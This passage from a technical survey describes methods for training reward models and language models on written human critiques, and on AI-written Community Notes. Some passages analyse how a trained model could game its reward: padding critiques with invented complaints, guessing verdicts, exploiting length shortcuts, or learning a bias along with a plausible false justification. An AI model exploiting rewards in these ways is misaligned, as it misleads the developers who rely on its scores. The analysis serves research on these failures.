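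The checker then compares the reward model's critique with the rubric and gives each point one of three labels:

- **Match** if the critique covers the point fully and correctly.
- **Missing** if the critique leaves the point out or covers only part of it.
- **Incorrect** if the critique contradicts the point.

If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these labels, in that order, the score is

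q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

This is an F1 score with precision m / (m + e) and recall m / (m + u + e). Suppose a critique matches three points (m = 3), misses one (u = 1) and contradicts one (e = 1). Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5, so q = 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had omitted the point it contradicted, q would have been 6/8, or 0.75. A contradiction lowers q more than an omission does, which discourages the reward model from guessing.

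The formula counts only points in the rubric, so a critique can add trivial or invented complaints without lowering its score. RM-NLHF's version does not have this gap. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods, which suggests that the reward model did not exploit the gap by writing more.

A right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q, which is 1.33 in the example, while a wrong verdict earns 0 however good its reasons look. This keeps a reward model from being rewarded for a thorough critique when it chooses the worse text. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this rule in RM-NLHF by giving the bonus for wrong verdicts too. Accuracy fell by about half a point on average, and progress stalled later in training. They had also found that wrong verdicts hardly ever came with sound critiques, so the stricter rule leaves little good reasoning unrewarded.

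Because q varies, attempts with better reasons earn higher rewards, so the reward model can learn even from a group of attempts that all reach the right verdict. Li and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but omit GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Dividing would make a tiny difference in reasons count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict.

When all eight attempts at a comparison are wrong, they all earn zero, so the score provides no training signal. EnGRICH then picks one failed attempt at random and shows the reward model its old critique, the rubric and the label on each point. It does not reveal the right choice or say that the first choice was wrong, since the reward model could then just switch. If the retry reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt. With q = 0.67, the retry gets an advantage of about 1.17 and the seven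 remaining failures get about −0.17 each. Training then makes the better critique more likely when the reward model is given only the original texts.

Lucky guesses can also be rewarded here. A retry that guesses instead of using the labels will be right half the time. Poor reasons would lower a correct guess's reward, but it would still be the highest in its group by a wide margin.

### What EnGRICH's results show

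The researchers trained reward models from two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Each was trained on up to 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. They tested the reward models on seven benchmarks of comparisons with known right answers. The table gives average scores.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
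| Outcome reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The choice of test questions in the benchmarks adds an error of about half a point to each average. EnGRICH's lead of about three points is too large for this error to explain, but RM-NLHF's lead over outcome reward on the smaller model is well within it.

On the larger model, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF did slightly worse than outcome reward alone. RC-GRPO can use only pairs with human critiques, so it trained on a fifth of the data, which may explain its result. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, but it had fewer human critiques and different base models than in its developers' own experiment, and developers usually tune their own methods better than others do. Even so, rewarding agreement with human reasons does not reliably beat rewarding correct verdicts. Imitating the critiques directly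 made the smaller model worse than it was before training.

The researchers removed the parts of EnGRICH one at a time to see which ones matter. These averages come from their scores on the seven benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No retries | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| No reward for reasons | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Reasons count only on pairs with human critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 |
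| Rubric writer stops learning after its first stage | 66.2 | 66.7 |

The last row is the most surprising. Training the rubric writer only on the 12,000 human critiques and then freezing it removes most of the advantage, and the larger model does worse than with outcome reward. In the full method, the rubric writer keeps training alongside the reward model. It gets a higher reward when its rubric gives higher scores to critiques that reached the right verdict. On pairs with human critiques, its rubric should also rank critiques that share a verdict in the same order as the human's own points would.

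This further training makes rubrics more useful, but it partly brings back outcome reward. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, a rubric succeeds if it separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If right verdicts often come with praise for length, a rubric point about length will separate them fairly well. The human critiques are meant to keep the rubric writer from learning such shortcuts.

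There is evidence that written critiques help. The researchers repeated the training with critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 pairs, keeping all 60,000 verdicts each time. Accuracy, the quality of the reward model's critiques and the share of rubrics without a mistake all rose with the number of critiques, and even the smaller sets brought gains. The checker barely improved, so a developer might be able to use an ordinary language model as the checker. The expensive human effort seems most useful for deciding what to look for.

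Even after training with a reward for reasons, 17% of the larger model's correct verdicts still had unreliable critiques by a measure like RM-NLHF's, compared with 26% without that reward. For the smaller model, the share was 28% with the reward and 34% without it.

The researchers also used the Gemma reward models to train policies. Each policy started as the same small Qwen model and wrote eight answers to every request. The reward model compared the answers in a knockout tournament, and each answer's final place determined its reward.

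| Reward model | Following exact instructions | General requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

All four reward models improved creative writing, but only the policy trained with EnGRICH got better at following exact instructions, such as a word limit. A reward model that gives superficial reasons, as o3-mini did when it accepted the heading on the adverts without checking it, should do the most harm on such instructions. The gains are only two or three points over outcome reward, and they come from short runs of 100 training steps.

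### What the score leaves out

Very different critiques can get the same score. In EnGRICH, a critique scores 0.67 if it has three matches, one omission and one contradiction, two matches and two omissions, or just one match and one omission. The formula also weights every point equally, so a point about a wrong number in a note counts no more than one about a clumsy sentence. RM-NLHF handles serious errors better, because a fatal error overrides everything else, but its bonus is all or nothing.

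The policy receives even less information. A reward model might write that a note uses last year's branch list, but during training the policy learns only that the note ranked sixth out of eight. The critique improves the ranking but isn't used again, although a developer could give it to an editing model. Li and colleagues tried this, and answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those of the other reward models. However, each reward model also chose the two answers to be edited, so EnGRICH's larger improvement may be partly due to better choices.

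RC-GRPO also loses details before scoring begins, because its first step drops vague, subjective and conflicting comments, along with praise. This makes scoring easier, but it can remove useful corrections. In one of its examples, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer said the user must mean Geoffrey Howe, and the other didn't recognise the name. An annotator pointed out that the man's first name was Douglas. The program discarded this remark as extraneous, even though Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers and both answers had missed him.

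Even if the remark had been kept, a reward model could have learned little from it without a way to look things up. EnGRICH's rubric writer has the same limit, since it sees only the request and the two answers. Human critiques can teach it to look for outdated figures, but not which figures are outdated.

### Whether the stated reasons are right

All these methods treat the human critique as the standard, so its mistakes carry over. For example, the half-right critique of the library note correctly reports that Elm Street has reopened but wrongly says the city has 15 libraries. If both claims end up in an EnGRICH rubric, a reward model that repeats both scores 1, one that mentions only Elm Street scores 0.67, and one that correctly says there are 14 libraries scores 0.5. The correction scores lowest because EnGRICH penalizes contradictions more than omissions, which is meant to discourage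 bluffing.

A human's list of reasons is also likely to be incomplete. Lai and colleagues accept that several valid arguments can support one verdict, but they think this matters little in practice because the strongest models nearly always agree with their reference reasons. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote those reference reasons, so the agreement may partly reflect strong models producing similar reasons. When Wang, Liu and colleagues compared models' reasons with points taken from human critiques, even the best models gave only about 40% of those points. That test was harder because it counted all the human points, not just the decisive one, and allowed each model only five reasons.

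A human baseline on the same test would be useful. HelpSteer3 has several critiques of each answer, so researchers could score one annotator's reasons against another's. If two people shared only half their points, a model that found 40% would be close to human level, and training it to score higher would teach it to copy one person's emphasis. Annotators do seem to differ a lot. For the creative-writing test set, the researchers started with 350 comparisons, each judged by three annotators, and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed.

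People may also decide first and find reasons afterwards, as raters on X may do when they choose tags. HelpSteer3's annotators might do the same, since each critique begins with an overall verdict. But Wang, Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge more carefully when they have to explain themselves. Both could be true, because having to give reasons may improve a verdict even if the reasons don't accurately describe how the person reached it.

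Some of the reasons in R-Align's training data are deliberate rationalisations. Where a collection contained only verdicts, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the winning answer and asked it to explain why that answer was better. If there was no important difference, they told it to cite minor factors such as tone or formatting. Human reasons alone therefore can't account for R-Align's improvement in policies. Reasons made up after the fact may be good enough, as long as they point to real differences between the texts.

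How much rationalisation matters depends on what the reward model is for. If a rater dislikes a note for political reasons and then finds a real error in it, the error is still worth learning about. Rationalisation is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to predict how raters will vote, because the error did not cause the vote and correcting the error would not change it. The worst case is a partisan verdict with a plausible but false justification. A reward model trained to match both would learn the bias and how to justify it, which would make the bias harder to notice than in a model that gives only a number.

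Researchers could test whether a rater's stated reason influenced their preference by correcting only the fault the rater named and asking the same rater to compare the texts again. The reason probably mattered if the preference weakens or reverses, but probably didn't if the rater keeps the same preference and gives a new reason.

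## Training directly on the words of a critique

A reward model may write a critique, but the policy it trains receives only a score or a rank. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train the policy on the text itself. A model answers differently after reading a critique, and most of these methods try to preserve that change when the critique is removed.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

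Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, treat a critique as a description of the answer it was written about. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy and train it as follows:

1. A model writes eight answers to each question.
2. A critic comments on one right answer and one wrong one.
3. The developer puts each comment in front of the question and trains the model to produce the answer that drew it.
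4. When the model is in use, the developer puts praise in front of the question, such as "Accurate and clear".

If x is the question, o the answer and c the comment, step 3 maximises

Σ log π(o | x, c).

The model therefore learns to write bad answers when the comment is bad and good ones when it is good. With enough data, the trained policy satisfies

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o),

where π_ref is the model that wrote the answers and p(c | x, o) is the chance that answer o draws comment c. Suppose 10% of drafts of the library note use the current branch list, and raters praise 80% of those but only 10% of the outdated ones. Asking for a praised note raises the share of current notes from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If raters praised outdated notes just as often, the share would stay at 10%.

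A second stage repeats the process with the model's own answers. The prompt puts praise before the question, the model writes an answer, and the critic comments on it. The model then trains on that answer with the critic's comment in place of the praise. If the prompt called for a clear answer but the critic finds it muddled, the model trains on it as an example of a muddled answer.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%, so training on the words worked about as well as reducing them to scores. Training on the words reached only 35.3% with one training update per batch of answers instead of four.

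Luo and colleagues say that the method needs no verifier, scores or data filtering, but their experiment used some of each. It dropped questions on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, and it used numerical scores to pick out the praise. A language model could probably sort praise from complaints without scores, so the discrepancy may not matter much in practice.

The policy seems to have learned what the comments mean. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right when asked for an answer that would be praised and 17.1% when asked for one that would be called incoherent. But training on praise for short answers made the answers even shorter, and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

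Another experiment used comments in the style of ordinary users, which were vaguer and more emotional than the reviewer-style ones. Accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style comments, but still well above the starting point. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, so the experiment tests a casual style more than the false or partisan claims that real users make.

### Blaming individual words

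*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses a critique to judge each token of an answer the model has already written. Distillation normally trains one model to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In SDPO, the teacher is the same model with the critique added to its prompt.

The model writes an answer y to a question x and receives feedback f. It then rereads its answer with the feedback in view and works out how likely it would now be to write each token. Training minimises

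Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t means the tokens before position t, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The teacher on the right stays fixed during each update, so the model without the feedback moves towards it. For a token that the model wrote, the effect comes down to a score,

A_t = log [ π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

which is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

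Take the last three words of the library note, "11 are open", and the critique that Elm Street has reopened, so 12 branches are open now. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Token | Probability without the critique | Probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| are | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| open | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |

If raters rejected the note, GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative score. SDPO puts nearly all of the penalty on "11". The later words get little of it because the model scores each one given that "11" has already been written. SDPO also scores alternative tokens that the model did not write. If the critique raises the probability of "12" from 0.05 to 0.85, "12" scores +2.83, so the model learns which token to write instead as well as which one was wrong.

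This calculation does not check whether the critique is correct. If the rater also wrongly claims that the city has 15 libraries, and the model's predictions follow that claim, the correct "14" gets a large negative score too.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO mainly on programming, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, which SDPO matched with a quarter as many attempts.

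If one of the model's other attempts at a problem had passed the tests, the teacher received that solution along with the error messages. In a shorter comparison, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct solutions alone and 48.3% with both. A rater's critique resembles the error message. The closest equivalent to the correct solution would be a version of the note that raters had already approved, and most posts don't have one.

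SDPO can work even when reading the feedback is not enough for the model to solve the problem. On nine very hard programming problems, the model almost never succeeded immediately after reading the feedback on a failed attempt. But when it kept training on such feedback, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for one long conversation that kept recent feedback in context. Identifying which tokens are likely wrong seems to be useful even before the model can produce the right replacements.

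The method needs a model that can interpret feedback well. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, but its advantage over GRPO grew with model size. The method also needs a stable teacher. When the researchers kept the teacher close to its starting point, accuracy peaked at 50.6%. When they let it change freely along with the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

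### Turning a good second attempt into a good first one

Hübotter and colleagues left open-ended writing for later work. Song and colleagues tested it, using a method in which the model writes a new answer after each critique instead of rescoring the old one.

The model writes a first answer, reads a critique and writes a second answer, y₁. Training then adjusts the probability of writing y₁ from the original request x alone, by maximising

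Σ (R(y₁) − b₀) × log π(y₁ | x),

where R is the reward and b₀ is the average reward of the first attempts, both treated as fixed numbers. A second attempt that beats the usual first attempt becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely. Fine-tuning on good revisions uses only the successes.

The choice of b₀ can determine whether the model learns from successful critiques. Suppose one of four library notes succeeds at first, and all four succeed after critiques. Ordinary GRPO would compare the second attempts only with one another, and since they all score the same, the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the first attempts' average score of 0.25 instead gives each second attempt a weight of 0.75.

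Song and colleagues also omit a correction that an unbiased method would need. The second attempts come from a model that has seen the critique, so the correction would weight each attempt by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. That ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each token in a 40-token attempt were 20% less likely without the critique, the ratio would be about 1 in 7,500, and a few unusual attempts would dominate training. The researchers found that accepting some bias worked better than using the correction, even when they capped the ratio.

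Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. It adds a loss,

−log π(c | x, y),

to ordinary reinforcement learning, where c is the critique of answer y. This gives the model something to learn from every failure. With rewards alone, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to get any useful signal. A note writer might learn that raters often object to old lists of closures, though not that Elm Street had reopened.

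A model trained this way can also criticise its own drafts when no critic is available. Song and colleagues had such a model do this for up to five rounds on logic puzzles and maths. Its answers improved more than those of models without this training, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

The learner in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table shows results for first attempts, which the learner made without seeing a critique. Language models scored the writing from 1 to 10.

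| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Simply rewarding both attempts taught the model to use critiques when it had them, but on most tasks it did little to improve the first attempt, which the model made without a critique.

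The gains were largest where the test resembled the training data. They were very large on puzzles but only two to four points on MATH500. The writing model was trained only on stories, and its lead over GRPO fell from about two points on stories to less than one on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked much less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the benefit may have come from the transfer of knowledge from a stronger model.

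### Retries only when every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. In that case, Critique-GRPO shows the model critiques of its failed answers and lets it try again (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*).

The researchers began with the 29% of training questions that Qwen2.5-7B still failed on all four attempts after ordinary GRPO training. When they told the model only that its answer was wrong, it solved 7% of these questions. Also giving it the correct final answer made no difference. When they gave it a step-by-step critique from another model, it solved 55%.

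In training, the model writes a group of answers, and a critic comments on every one. When the critic is a language model, its verdict also decides the reward. If all the answers fail, the model in training reads the comments and tries again. The developer adds a few of the retries to the group, choosing correct ones first, and computes

A = R − average reward of all first attempts and retries in the group.

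Eight failed notes and one successful retry have an average reward of 0.11, so the retry gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. Training then makes the retry more likely in response to the original question. It also gives extra weight to tokens in the retry that the model was unlikely to write on its own, since that is where the critique made a difference.

Qwen2.5-7B trained with Critique-GRPO, using GPT-4o as the critic, averaged 47.1% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 42.7% for the best version of GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 68.3% and 64.5%. When the critique was only a statement that the answer was wrong, the averages were 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.0% for Qwen3-8B. For both models, a little over half the gain over GRPO depended on the critique's content, and the rest came from getting another try.

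Even these modest gains are uncertain. AMC 2023, one of the eight tests, has only 40 questions but accounts for nearly two-thirds of the lead on Qwen2.5-7B. This test also makes it hard to tell which part of the method matters most.

Qwen3-8B did almost as well when it wrote the critiques itself, averaging 68.1%. This is encouraging for training models on maths, but it gives little evidence about critiques like the one about Elm Street, which the model could not have written.

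MulFeRL, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, also saves retries for groups in which every answer fails, and it asks for no critique before then. The critic writes a single summary of what went wrong, and the model makes eight new attempts with the summary in view. It can do this twice, and what happens next depends on the results:

- If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures in the same group.
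- If all of them succeed, there is nothing to compare within the group, so training pairs each success with a failure from the previous round.
- If all of them still fail after two rounds, the model skips the question.

For a success y⁺ and an earlier failure y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( τ [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − γ ] ),

where σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and s is the average log probability per token compared with a reference copy of the model. The constants τ and γ control how strongly training separates the two. In words, the model learns to prefer what it wrote after the critique to what it wrote before.

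This design protects the policy from some bad critiques, because a critique has no effect unless a checker confirms that it led to a right answer. On X, raters would have to do the checking. The summary is a weak point for human feedback because it concentrates on the most common failure in the group. If three library notes draw complaints about sarcasm and one draws the comment about Elm Street, the summary may leave out Elm Street.

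With GPT-4o as the critic, MulFeRL averaged 68.4% on eight reasoning tests with Qwen3-4B, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. This is somewhat surprising, because MulFeRL trains on retries with the critique still in the model's context, and Song and colleagues found that such training seldom improves first attempts. MulFeRL may do better because it allows retries only when all eight answers to a question fail, whereas Song and colleagues' model got a second attempt after any failed answer. MulFeRL also takes more computation than the other methods, particularly early in training, when failures are common.

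### Weaker critics

Li and colleagues ran four of these methods on Qwen3-4B with critics of different strengths. GRPO, which uses no critiques, averaged 61.2% on the same tests.

| Critic | SDPO | Predicting critiques | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (the learner's own starting version) | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
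| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

With the weakest critic, three of the four methods did worse than using no critiques, and MulFeRL only matched GRPO. The comparison comes from the MulFeRL paper, so it may overstate that method's lead. Such bias is less likely to explain why every method did worse with the weakest critic than with the strongest, which is the most relevant result here for anyone who wants to train on human suggestions.

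A weak model like Qwen3-1.7B knows less than the learner about almost everything, but a human rater who writes badly and misjudges half the notes may still know something the learner doesn't, such as that a library has reopened. Training on maths problems would not show the value of such a rater.

None of these critics had political reasons to mislead the learner, either. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may not learn from misleading feedback, but a persuasive false critique could also teach it the wrong thing. SDPO and critique prediction would train directly on such a critique. MulFeRL would ignore it if the retries failed, but on contested notes the judgment that a retry succeeded might itself be partisan. Critique-GRPO offers less protection when the critic also decides the rewards.

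### Training on users' replies

Two groups have trained models on what real people wrote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to chat logs, using a user's next message as the feedback. In one example, a user asks for "YES or NO", the model answers "YES" but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Rescoring the answer with the complaint in context penalises the extra words but not "YES".

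With this approach, nobody has to decide beforehand which messages are feedback, a step that Liu and colleagues' automatic detector often got wrong. Unrelated messages should have little effect on SDPO's training, because they barely change the probabilities of the old answer. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the scores on the email were close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this in a small set of illustrative examples, which are encouraging but do not give an error rate.

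They trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection others had filtered for signs of feedback, then on 14,000 chosen at random. These results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | Filtered chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
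| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on filtered chats produced small gains on every test. Training on random chats produced smaller gains and slightly lowered two scores. Results also varied by model. Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult requests.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so Qwen was learning from comments on other models' mistakes. That could make the gains smaller than in live use. Shuffling the replies between conversations would show how much of the improvement depends on what users said. Without that test, it is hard to rule out that rescoring answers with almost any extra text would help a little.

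*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closer to fine-tuning on revisions. Llama 3.1 8B rewrites an answer in response to the user's next message, and direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. The prompt also includes a short summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations.

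Comparing rewrites guided by users' comments with rewrites made from scratch separates the effect of the comments from the benefit of another try. An OpenAI o3 judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, taking each user's history into account. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites from scratch and 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by users. About 70% of the gain therefore came without the users' comments. On AlpacaEval, which does not consider personal tastes, the comments made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%).

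The experiment may have understated the value of the critiques. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones by Llama but kept the users' messages. A user who complained that ChatGPT's answer lacked a statistic might then seem to be complaining about a Llama answer that included it.

Filtering mattered far more than the choice of rewrite. The researchers used reward models to drop poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original. Without this step, the gain on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that model judges often prefer the unrepaired answer, so this filter may also remove some of the best corrections.

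Ten participants each judged 50 answers and preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, which would have been the better test of whether the users' comments helped.

Jin and colleagues also found that comments from 1,268 users were more useful than a similar amount of data from 10 users. Community Notes has a few very active raters and many occasional ones, so a developer may want to limit how much any one person contributes.

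Another reason for such a limit comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who prove that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO raises the hidden reward of whoever wrote the reply. In a chat, that is the person the model is supposed to please. They had a model play a user who liked short, casual summaries, and after 50 replies the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed, the trained model soon adapted to the new preference.

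A Community Note has to satisfy more people than the one who writes a critique of it. A policy that adapts to one user within 50 replies could adapt just as quickly to one prolific partisan. SDPO has no equivalent of the rater factor, so a developer would have to check whether raters with other viewpoints agree with a critique before training on it.

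## Training an AI note writer on community feedback

In the 2025 paper that suggested free-text critiques for Community Notes, Li and colleagues also proposed training a note writer on the likely reactions of many raters who disagree with one another. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A writer trained on one person's replies learns that person's taste instead. X has since trained an AI writer on Community Notes data but has published little about how.

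### A reward made of predicted ratings

The proposal changes where the reward comes from:

1. The policy writes several notes on a post.
2. A reward model predicts how raters with different viewpoints would rate each note.
3. The Community Notes scoring equation combines the predictions into a helpfulness score.
4. Training makes the notes with higher predicted scores more likely.

A predicted score is available immediately, whereas real ratings take hours to arrive and most notes never get a verdict. The predicted score can also rank notes that would all have ended up undecided. If four drafts of the library note had predicted scores of 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.44, with an average of 0.37, GRPO would give them advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.5.

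Li and colleagues also expected written critiques to be useful for training, but the reward they describe uses only ratings. A comment about Elm Street could affect that reward only by changing the reward model's predictions.

### Supernotes and the simulated jury

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had already built most of this reward model for *Supernotes*, which merges several undecided notes on a post into a single note that both sides might accept. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 candidates for each post and used a simulated jury to pick the best, without training the writer.

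The AI note writer received the existing notes along with the tags raters had given them. When the researchers tried different prompts, the tags seemed to be among the parts that mattered most. Filters then removed candidate notes that sounded biased or speculative, were longer than 280 characters, or contained a link not in the original notes.

Each juror stands for a real rater and is described by two numbers, the rater factor and how generously the person usually rates. A neural network combines these with numerical summaries of the post and the note, and outputs a probability for each of the three possible ratings. The researchers used 2.1 million past ratings to train and test it.

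The program draws each juror's rating at random from those probabilities. If every juror is 60% likely to choose "helpful", always picking the most likely rating would make the jury unanimous, while random draws produce about 60% approval. Drawing at random cut the average error in the predicted helpfulness score from 0.16 to 0.09. Among competing notes on the same post, the jury's favourite had the highest real score 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate of guessing. With more than three notes, the figure was 49%.

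De and colleagues then paid 42 Americans, half on the left and half on the right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Without knowing which was which, the participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds across the two experiments, a random candidate would have beaten the best existing note about 65% of the time. So the jury helped, but more than half of the advantage probably came from merging the notes.

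The experiment also hints at a problem with using the jury's score as a training reward. De and colleagues tested only Supernotes for which the jury predicted a score above 0.40, X's threshold for showing a note. When people rated them, the average score was 0.32. Part of the shortfall is due to the scoring algorithm's penalty on notes with few ratings, since each note had only about five ratings. But the highest of 100 uncertain predictions is also likely to be too high. Reinforcement learning could make this worse because it searches for high predictions much more extensively than picking one note from 100 does.

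An average error of 0.09 is also large compared with the differences between drafts. The four library drafts above differ by at most 0.13, so their order could easily be wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would still give them full-sized advantages.

The jury's worst limitation is that it cannot check facts, because it receives the text of the note but not the pages behind the links. "11 are open" and "12 are open" would be nearly identical inputs, so training a policy on the jury's verdicts would do little to reward finding the correct number. Participants judged the Supernotes' context and sources, but nobody checked the notes for accuracy.

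### How the Community Writer handles a note

Miller and colleagues describe X's own AI writer, the Community Writer. If the library post attracted enough attention, it would go through the following stages.

Posts enter the system when users request a note or ask Grok whether a claim is true. A model then filters them, using each post's text, author and engagement to predict whether any note on it would reach Helpful status. In the largest feed, it discards 83% of all posts but only about a quarter of those on which people wrote a Helpful note.

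Two models search the web and X, and each can draft up to three notes. One is Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data and needs only a short prompt. CN Grok also receives the X posts that users most often suggested as sources when they requested the note. Someone who knew about Elm Street's reopening could therefore help before any note existed by linking to a post about it. The ClaimOpinion model then picks the best draft from each writer.

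A customised Grok model, trained to predict whether a note will become Helpful, filters out weak drafts. Another model compares each draft with the writer's latest 100 Helpful notes and latest 100 failures, and rejects drafts that repeat a specific mistake. For posts with pictures or video, a further check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. For example, if a note claims that a photo of a closed library is old, a cited page must show the same photo. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes on about 195,000 posts in its four main feeds (counting a post once per feed) and submitted notes on 19% of them.

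Once raters can see a note, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute to decide whether to withdraw it. The model uses a logistic regression to estimate whether the note will become Helpful, based on the counts of ratings and tags from raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors. It also uses combinations of these counts, so it can learn that objections from both sides are worse than the same number from one side. Miller and colleagues trained it on snapshots from the first 30 ratings of past notes, because it must decide before all the ratings are in. It can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if its confidence is very high, and it applies its normal threshold from the fifth rating.

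Suppose the first three raters of the library note come from different groups and all tick "Incorrect information". The Deletion Model might withdraw the note so that other raters don't have to read it. But Miller and colleagues describe no step that passes the tag back to the writer with a request to recheck the numbers. The deleted note joins the list of recent failures, and the model that reads this list has to infer what went wrong. A note with one outdated figure may therefore be treated the same as a note that fact-checks a joke, although the first is much easier to fix.

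Acting on three ratings also gives the earliest raters a lot of power. Three people who object to a note for political reasons might get it removed before anyone else sees it. Counting ratings separately for each viewpoint should help, but Miller and colleagues do not report how the Deletion Model performs against organised raters.

When the Community Writer retries an undecided note, a filter accepts the new version only if it differs enough from the old one, for example by adding a claim, improving a source or cutting something unnecessary. Of 36,632 posts sent for revision in June, 1,363 led to a submitted new note and 78, or about one in 470, led to a Helpful one.

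These figures are weak evidence about the value of critiques, because Miller and colleagues do not describe giving the ratings or tags to the model that writes the revision. They are closer to a test of whether a second attempt helps. Nearly every post got a new draft, but the filters rejected most of these drafts as too weak or too similar to the original.

### What X has disclosed about the training

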